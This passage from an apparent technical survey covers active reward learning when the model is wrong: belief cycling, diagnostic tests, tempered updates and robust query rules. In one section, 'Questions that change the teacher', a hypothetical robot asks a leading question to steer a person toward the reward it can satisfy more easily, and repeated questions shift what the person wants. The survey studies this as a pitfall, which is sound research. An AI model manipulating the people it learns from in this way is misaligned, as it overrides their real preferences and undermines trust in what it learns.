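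Esponda and colleagues study what happens when an agent's actions don't settle, by tracking the share of times it has taken each action so far. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 with probability 3/4 after the first action and 1/4 after the second. The agent wrongly believes that its action doesn't affect this probability, and considers every value from 0 to 1 possible. It earns more from the first action when the outcome is 0, and more from the second when it is 1. Taking either action therefore makes the other look better. The agent switches forever, but the share of each action tends to one half, and the agent's belief about the probability of outcome 1 settles on 1/2.

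With only two candidates, the belief can't settle in the middle this way, because no candidate lies between them. Esponda and colleagues prove that the belief converges when the candidates form a continuous one-dimensional range, every mix of actions has a unique closest fit, and only finitely many candidates are consistent with an equilibrium.

With three actions, even the shares may never settle. In another of the paper's examples, each action moves the belief to a point where the agent prefers the next action, with the third leading back to the first. The shares could in principle stay at one third each, but any small deviation grows until they follow a fixed loop. Because the shares average over the whole history, each lap takes longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, so the learner can look settled for a very long time before it moves on.

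Li and Oikonomou prove that such a loop cannot occur with only two actions if the agent cares only about current payoffs and its candidates satisfy some mild conditions. The shares of the two actions then always converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

### Cycling under posterior sampling

Learners that explore by posterior sampling, acting on a random draw from their belief, can cycle too. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study this method with candidates that may all be wrong. With two candidates that recommend different actions, and leaving aside exact ties, they find three possible outcomes:

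| Regime | What the results of the actions favour | Long-run belief |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | Each action supports the candidate that recommends it | Certain of one candidate, depending on early luck |
| Uniform dominance | Both actions support the same candidate | Certain of that candidate |
| Self-defeating | Each action supports the other candidate | Fluctuates forever |

In the self-defeating regime, the probability that the belief lies in any range between 0 and 1 tends to a fixed positive value. The agent keeps taking the worse action a constant fraction of the time, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

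Their pricing example shows that the direction of an error can matter. A seller is choosing between two candidates for the overall level of demand, and has a fixed, wrong idea of how sharply demand falls as the price rises. If the seller underestimates the fall, demand at a high price can be lower than either candidate predicts, which supports the low-demand candidate and leads the seller to lower the price. Demand can then be higher than either candidate predicts, which supports the high-demand candidate and leads the seller to raise the price again. If the seller overestimates the fall, this cycle is impossible and the belief converges.

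Permanent fluctuation among all the candidates becomes less likely as their number grows. It requires a belief at which the average evidence for and against each candidate balances. If the strength of the evidence is drawn at random from a distribution symmetric around zero, m candidates have such a balance point with probability 2^(1−m), which is 1/2 for two candidates and about 0.2% for ten. The belief may still rule out most candidates and cycle among the rest. For more than two candidates, Dai and colleagues give sufficient but not necessary conditions for each outcome, and their analysis covers only finite sets of candidates.

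### What carries over to reward learning

The agents in these economic models choose actions for their payoffs and observe the payoffs they receive. A reward learner observes only the teacher's answers, and it may choose queries purely for information. These differences change what the theorems imply for a reward learner.

Information gain falls to zero as a learner approaches certainty, but the difference in payoff between two actions usually does not. If the kitchen robot were certain of H0, it would expect to learn nothing from either pair, so both would count as optimal. Asking about pair a forever would then meet both conditions for a Berk–Nash equilibrium, with information gain in place of payoff, but the robot never settles into that equilibrium.

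The results of Esponda and colleagues are easier to apply here, because they allow any rule that picks an action from the current belief, whether or not it maximises a payoff. This covers the robot's rule, which is to ask about pair a when H1 is ahead and about pair b when H0 is ahead. Their theorem confirms that the share of questions about each pair tends to one half.

Dai and colleagues say that the regime depends on the misspecification and not on the decision rule. This is true of the rules they compare, which agree on the action that each candidate recommends, but query rules need not agree on this. At a belief of 0.8 in H1, the robot expects "faster" with probability 0.82 on pair a and "quieter" with probability 0.58 on pair b. Volume removal chooses pair b because its answer is less predictable, and H1 is right about pair b. The answers strengthen the robot's belief in H1, and it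 eventually stops asking about pair a, which would have exposed the mistake. With the same person and the same two candidates, a robot that maximises information gain cycles forever, while one that uses volume removal becomes certain of whichever candidate gets ahead.

### Questions that change the teacher

So far, the teacher's answer probabilities have stayed fixed while the learner's belief changed. A learner may also influence the teacher, and it may have a reason to do so if it earns reward while it learns.

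Suppose the robot considers A and B equally likely, and will clean according to whichever reward the person's answer indicates. It expects to earn 10 if that reward is A and 6 if it is B, because A is easier to satisfy. A neutral question gets each answer half the time, so the expected score is 8. If the robot first shows the person how much time the noisy method saves, 90% of people say they don't mind the noise, whatever they felt before, which raises the expected score to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. A robot that judges itself by the reward it ends up with will choose the leading question.

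Armstrong, Leike and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020). A process is unriggable if the learner cannot change the expected result of its own learning:

expected final probability of R = current probability of R

for every reward R and every way the learner might behave. The leading question violates this condition because it raises the expected final probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9.

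A learner that does exact Bayesian updating about a fixed fact always satisfies the condition under its own beliefs, because its posterior is a martingale. A robot that knew how the leading question works would expect the same answer from 90% of people under both A and B, so the question would have no information gain and the robot's belief would stay at 0.5. Rigging becomes possible when the robot takes such answers at face value, or when its designers define the reward as whatever the person ends up saying.

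An unriggable process can still ignore what the person wants. For example, a robot that flips a coin to decide between A and B keeps the expected probability of each at 0.5. A stricter condition, called uninfluenceability, requires that the robot's belief reflect uncertainty only about facts that its actions cannot change. This rules out the coin flip, because the robot creates the result by flipping. But the condition doesn't ensure that the robot learns the right fact, because a robot that always adopts the opposite of what the person wants also satisfies it.

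Both conditions are hard to meet with human feedback, because what a robot does generally affects what people tell it. Its questions may even change what they want. Suppose a person starts with reward A, but repeated questions about noise make them notice it more, until their reward is B. A robot that keeps asking will become certain of B and predict the person's answers correctly, even though it set out to help someone with reward A. Posterior consistency assumes one true reward, so it doesn't determine which of the two the robot should have learned.

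In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose reward can change over time and in response to the system's actions. They compare eight definitions of what the system should aim for. Each one either allows influence the person would not want or makes the system too cautious.

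## Finding out whether the conditions hold, and repairing them

Barnett and colleagues stop their learner when the entropy of its belief reaches a threshold, but one can't tell from this whether the belief has reached the true reward. A learner with the wrong model can even reach such a threshold sooner than one with the right model.

Suppose the teacher has reward A and β = 1, and the kitchen robot keeps asking (2, 1) until its probability for either A or B reaches 0.95, at which point the entropy is about 0.2 nats. If the robot knows β, it stops after roughly 25 answers on average and picks B in at most about one run in twenty. If it assumes β = 4, it stops after about five answers and picks B in 73% of runs. It treats the answer "second" as almost impossible under A, so a first answer of "second" raises its probability for B from 0.5 to 0.965.

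*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains that Bayesian methods capture uncertainty within the model, but not uncertainty about whether the model is correct. It adds that an adaptive learner with a wrong model sometimes gets stuck on similar queries and collects poor data. Checking the model therefore requires answers to queries that the learner's query rule would not have chosen.

### Testing predictions on random queries

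The most direct check is to draw some queries at random, keep their answers out of the update, and compare the learner's predictions with those answers. The teacher in the earlier example picks the faster option with probability 0.731 whether the options differ by one unit of time (x = 1) or two (x = 2). The robot that maximised information gain asked only about pairs with x = 2, where its weight of 0.5 fits perfectly, so its own data will never reveal a problem. But for pairs with x = 1, it predicts 0.622 instead of 0.731.

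The robot that asked random queries and chose between weights of 0.5 and 1 became certain of 1. It predicts that the teacher will pick the faster option 88% of the time at x = 2, when the real figure is 73%. A designer could test this prediction by collecting 59 held-out answers at x = 2 and rejecting the model if 12 or more favour the slower option. About 7 would do so if the prediction were right, and about 16 at the real rate. The test would wrongly reject a correct model 4.6% of the time and detect this error 90.6% of the time. These are exact binomial probabilities for a one-sided test, which can detect only overconfidence.

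One random pair in five has x = 2, so collecting 59 such answers takes about 295 random queries. Smaller prediction errors take more answers to detect. Telling a predicted 0.88 from an actual 0.83 takes about 410 answers at x = 2 for similar error rates.

Averaging over all queries can hide the error. If the robot may choose any positive weight, random queries lead it to a weight of 0.77. It then predicts 0.68 at x = 1 and 0.82 at x = 2. These predictions average 0.71 over the random pairs, close to the true 0.73. The designer should compare predictions with answers separately for each kind of query.

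The designer can also score predictions by log-likelihood. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, did this in their user studies, reserving 10 of every 40 queries as random test queries. Comparing scores shows which of two learners predicts better, but both could still be wrong. To check a single learner, the designer can compare its score with the score its own model predicts. For the robot with a weight of 1, the predicted average at x = 2 is −0.37 nats per answer, and the actual average is −0.66.

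Good predictions are necessary but not sufficient. The robot that wrongly assumed the teacher could see crumbs under the fridge would pass all of these tests.

### Checking whether the teacher is consistent

Asking about the same pair twice measures the teacher's error rate without assuming anything about the reward. If the teacher picks the first option with probability P, independently each time, the two answers agree with probability

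P² + (1 − P)²

For P = 0.731, the predicted probability of agreement is 0.607. If a robot asks the teacher about ten such pairs twice each, independent answers would agree on all ten less than 1% of the time. Agreement well above the predicted rate suggests that the teacher repeats their mistakes. A delay between the two questions helps, because someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it.

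Asking a second teacher can reveal persistent errors that a retest can't. Suppose two teachers share a reward, and each misreads each pair with probability 0.2 and never changes their mind. Each gives the same answers on a retest, but the two agree with each other on only 68% of pairs. The designer can work out the 20% error rate from that figure, but only if the teachers misread pairs independently. Mistakes that both teachers make go unnoticed, and disagreement may also mean that they want different things.

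Cycles among three options are another warning sign, but a single cycle is weak evidence, because a teacher who values all three equally produces a cycle by chance in a quarter of rounds. A better test is to compare how often cycles run in each direction, since the logistic model with a fixed β makes both directions equally likely whatever the rewards are. For example, if sweeping, mopping and vacuuming have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, each direction occurs in 6.4% of rounds.

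The earlier teacher with circular preferences produces a cycle in 41% of rounds, and 95% of those cycles go in the same direction. Under the logistic model, six cycles would all go in the same direction with probability 1/32. This teacher produces six cycles in about 15 rounds, or 45 answers.

A teacher who ranks the options consistently can also fail this test. If they choose against their ranking 26.9% of the time on every pair, however large the gap between the options, one direction of the cycle occurs in 14.4% of rounds and the other in 5.3%. The majority answers on each pair show which problem the designer has. If they form a ranking, as they do for this teacher, the designer needs a different error model. If they form a cycle, as they do for the other teacher, no single reward function can fit them.

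### Running the learner again

Since learners with a correct model should agree in the long run, runs that end with different rewards are a warning sign. The designer can reuse stored answers to try different priors, but usually needs new answers to try a different query rule.

Repeated runs work best when early luck determines the outcome. In the previous section, a robot using volume removal became certain of H1 or H0 depending on which got ahead early. Four independent runs would all agree only one time in eight.

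Disagreements that emerge more slowly take many answers to detect. The random and information-seeking robots settle on weights of 0.77 and 0.5, but each would need about 600 answers before a test with a 5% false-alarm rate had a 90% chance of telling the results apart. A test with the same error rates would need about 200 random held-out queries to detect the information-seeking robot's mistake.

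### Repairs that can restore convergence

According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), the natural repair is to extend the model so that it can match the real data more closely. The convergence theorems apply again if the extended model contains the teacher's real answer probabilities and meets the theorems' other conditions. But the queries must then distinguish between values of the new parameters as well as between rewards.

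Suppose the teacher tends to favour whichever option comes first. The robot can add a bias b:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

If the teacher has reward A and b = 0.5, the log odds of "first" on (2, 1) are 1.5. When the robot swaps the two options, they are −0.5. Half the difference between these figures is the reward gap, 1, and half their sum is the bias, 0.5. In the span test, b acts as the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1, so the robot needs three linearly independent queries instead of two.

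The robot can reanalyze old answers with the larger model. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* points out that using a wrong model only to gather data does not, in theory, invalidate a later Bayesian analysis with a correct one. But this helps only if the old queries contain the necessary information. If the robot asked only (2, 1) and (4, 3), always in the same order, no reanalysis can separate b from both weights.

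Other error parameters cost more. Suppose the robot allows for inattention by assuming that the teacher guesses with probability ε:

P(faster preferred) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−wx))

This can fit the teacher who picks the faster option 73.1% of the time at both x = 1 and x = 2, but only with ε near 0.54 and a very large w. Weights of 10 and 100 fit equally well. The robot now predicts the answers correctly and learns that the teacher prefers to save time, but not how much a unit of time is worth. To learn this, it would have to compare time saved with something of known value. At the extreme, a separate error parameter for every query would let any reward fit any answers, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

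When people have different reward functions, the learner needs more than one. If each answer is labeled with the person who gave it, the learner can learn each person's reward function separately. Otherwise it can use a mixture model, which assumes that each answer comes from one of M reward functions with unknown probabilities.

Pairwise comparisons may not be enough to learn a mixture. Suppose people's answers split evenly on every pair of three cleaning methods. Everyone might be indifferent, or half the people might rank sweeping first, mopping second and vacuuming third, while the other half rank them in reverse. If the robot instead asks people to rank all three methods at once, indifferent people will give all six orders equally often, while the divided group will give mainly two.

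Myers and colleagues therefore use rankings of K options. Their answer model assumes that a person picks the best option by the logistic rule, then the best of those remaining, and so on. An earlier theorem, which they extend to larger sets of options, implies that the answers determine the mixture for almost all parameter values if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Rankings of six options are enough for two rewards, and rankings of eight for up to six. The rewards are still known only up to an added constant, and nothing determines which reward is called the first.

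They conclude that their algorithm recovers the true parameters in the limit of unlimited queries. But the theorem shows only that the answers can separate the mixtures. Convergence also requires the learner to keep choosing queries whose answers separate them. Kujala's theorem could provide this if its conditions hold.

In simulations with two rewards and 15 rankings, the mixture model's error fell as answers came in, while a model with one reward didn't improve. Two user studies compared queries chosen by information gain with random queries. In one, 24 participants ranked spacecraft landings while switching between two goals, and the learner wasn't told which goal applied. With information gain, the learner reached the same predictive score with about 35% fewer rankings. In the other, 13 pairs of people ranked ways for a robot to put away a banana, and the learner needed about 10% fewer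 rankings.

The learner has to know M in advance. Myers and colleagues suggest fitting models with different values of M, and held-out predictions could help choose between them. But if M is too small, the learner must again combine different people's preferences.

### Tempered updates

When a designer doesn't know what is missing from the model, one option is to give each answer less weight. A tempered update raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1:

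new belief ∝ old belief × likelihood^α

Tempering multiplies each answer's contribution to the log odds by α, so it can't change which candidate the evidence favours. The robot that assumes β = 4 when the teacher has β = 1 moves towards B by an average of 0.40 nats per answer, or 0.10 with α = 0.25. If the mix of queries is fixed, tempering leads to the same closest-fit reward, only more slowly.

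Tempering helps when the main problem is overconfidence. For the robot that counted one repeated 4-to-1 answer ten times, α = 0.1 brings the odds back to the correct 4 to 1. If it had counted the answer a hundred times, the same α would be too high. In the previous section's cycling example, α = 0.1 would reduce the robot's swings roughly tenfold, so it would almost never reach 0.95 on a wrong reward and stop there.

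*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) derives tempering from a game against an adversary. The designer chooses how to select queries, and the adversary then chooses the real relationship between the unknown and the answers to make the queries as uninformative as possible. The average KL divergence of this choice from the assumed model is limited. The tempered update is the best update against this adversary, and a looser limit means a smaller α.

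The game also gives a matching query rule. When α is close to 1, the rule maximises approximately

information gain − ((1 − α)/2) × V

where V is the variance of the information actually gained. The rule therefore avoids queries that are very informative on average but unreliable.

They tested the method on two problems with a wrong noise model, using 10,000 simulated experiments for each. One was a linear regression with more extreme errors than the model assumed. The other was an A/B test, which compares the success rates of two variants, with more variation than the model assumed. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimates:

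| α | Regression, random queries | Regression, chosen queries | A/B test, random queries | A/B test, chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary update) | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 0.237 | 0.522 | 0.253 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

The robust method reduced the error by about a third in the A/B test with chosen queries, but by only 4% in the regression. Smaller values of α also made the stated uncertainty more accurate. The best α differed between the problems, and Abdulsamad and colleagues say the designer has to choose it subjectively before seeing any data.

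A method can lower the error without converging. In another A/B test with 100 subjects, the robust rule with α = 0.147 put every subject in the same group. The average error fell from 0.106 to 0.071, but a learner that kept making this choice would never learn the other group's success rate.

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) replaces the likelihood with other loss functions, which can give less weight to answers far from what the learner expects, and changes the query rule to match. The most robust loss requires answers on a continuous scale, so it can't be used when the answer is a choice between two options.

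In one of their tasks, which is close to reward learning, a simulated person uses a slider to say how much they prefer one basket of goods to another, and the learner asks ten queries. Tempering with α = 0.6 gave low error when answers were correct, when each answer had a 40% chance of being corrupted, and when the noise was misjudged. But in a drug-concentration task, the robust methods lagged behind ordinary updating when the model was correct, and tempering with α = 0.2 got worse with more data when the model was wrong. In a regression task, even the preferred version's prediction error rose from 1.60 to 2.47 when 30% of observations were corrupted.

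### Query rules designed for wrong models

Changing only the query rule can make a wrong model less harmful, but no query rule can make it correct. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, divide the prediction error under a wrong model into three parts:

- the error of the best candidate, which no amount of data can reduce;
- the difference between the learned candidate and the best one;
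- an interaction term, which is positive when these two errors tend to point in the same direction and negative when they tend to cancel.

Their query rule selects informative queries that also resemble those the learner will face later and are likely to make the errors cancel. In the time-saving example, the robot that asks only about x = 2 predicts probabilities with a mean squared error of 0.0094 over all pairs. Random queries reduce this error to 0.0035, but no single weight can reduce it to zero.

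Tang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the prediction error. The bound is proportional to the largest ratio between how often a query occurs in use and how often it occurs in the training data. For a robot that never asks about x = 1, this ratio is infinite. Drawing a share ε of the training queries at random from the distribution in use keeps the ratio at or below 1/ε. The theorem assumes a finite set of candidates and independent training data, so it doesn't directly cover adaptive queries. If the model is wrong, the bound doesn't tend to zero.

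They report that their rule beat rules designed for only some of the same goals. Barlas and colleagues got less encouraging results when they used it as a baseline with its recommended settings. In the drug-concentration task with a wrong model, its error was so much higher than the other methods' that they left it off the main graph.

Two other proposals try to make the measure of information more robust. According to Abdulsamad and colleagues, Go and Isaac (2022) protect against a wrong prior by considering the worst case among nearby priors. Catanach and Das (2023) measure information under the true process instead of the assumed one, but the designer must specify a class of models that contains the true process. If the designer can do that, the learner could use the same class for its updates.

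### Directing queries at what earlier teaching missed

*Asking Smarter Questions* considers a robot that learned from demonstrations by a person who attended to some features and neglected others. An existing method sorts the features into well taught, underspecified (relevant but neglected) and irrelevant. The robot keeps its belief about the well-taught features, uses a flat prior for the underspecified ones, and concentrates its prior near zero for the irrelevant ones. Selecting pairs by information gain then favours those that differ in the underspecified features.

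In simulations of two tabletop tasks, this robot scored 13.0% higher than a standard active learner after five queries and 11.3% higher after ten, averaged over 20 cases. The score was the true reward of the behaviour the robot rated best. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries. The improvement is in speed. A standard learner would eventually overcome the misleading demonstrations if its model of comparisons were correct, because a fixed number of them provides only finite evidence.

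The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on, and then update as if the person ignored the others. In a study with 12 people, both the new prior and these explanations significantly improved the learned reward. But the experimenters gave the robot the correct sorting of features, so the study didn't test the diagnosis.

Explanations can also prevent convergence. In simulations with one underspecified feature, they improved the robot's score at first but later reduced it. If people consider only that feature, their answers give no information about the weights on the others, so the queries fail the span test. The robot has to return to ordinary comparisons to learn how the person trades off the features. Some participants said they preferred to balance the features themselves, and if people do this despite the instruction, the robot's answer model is wrong again.
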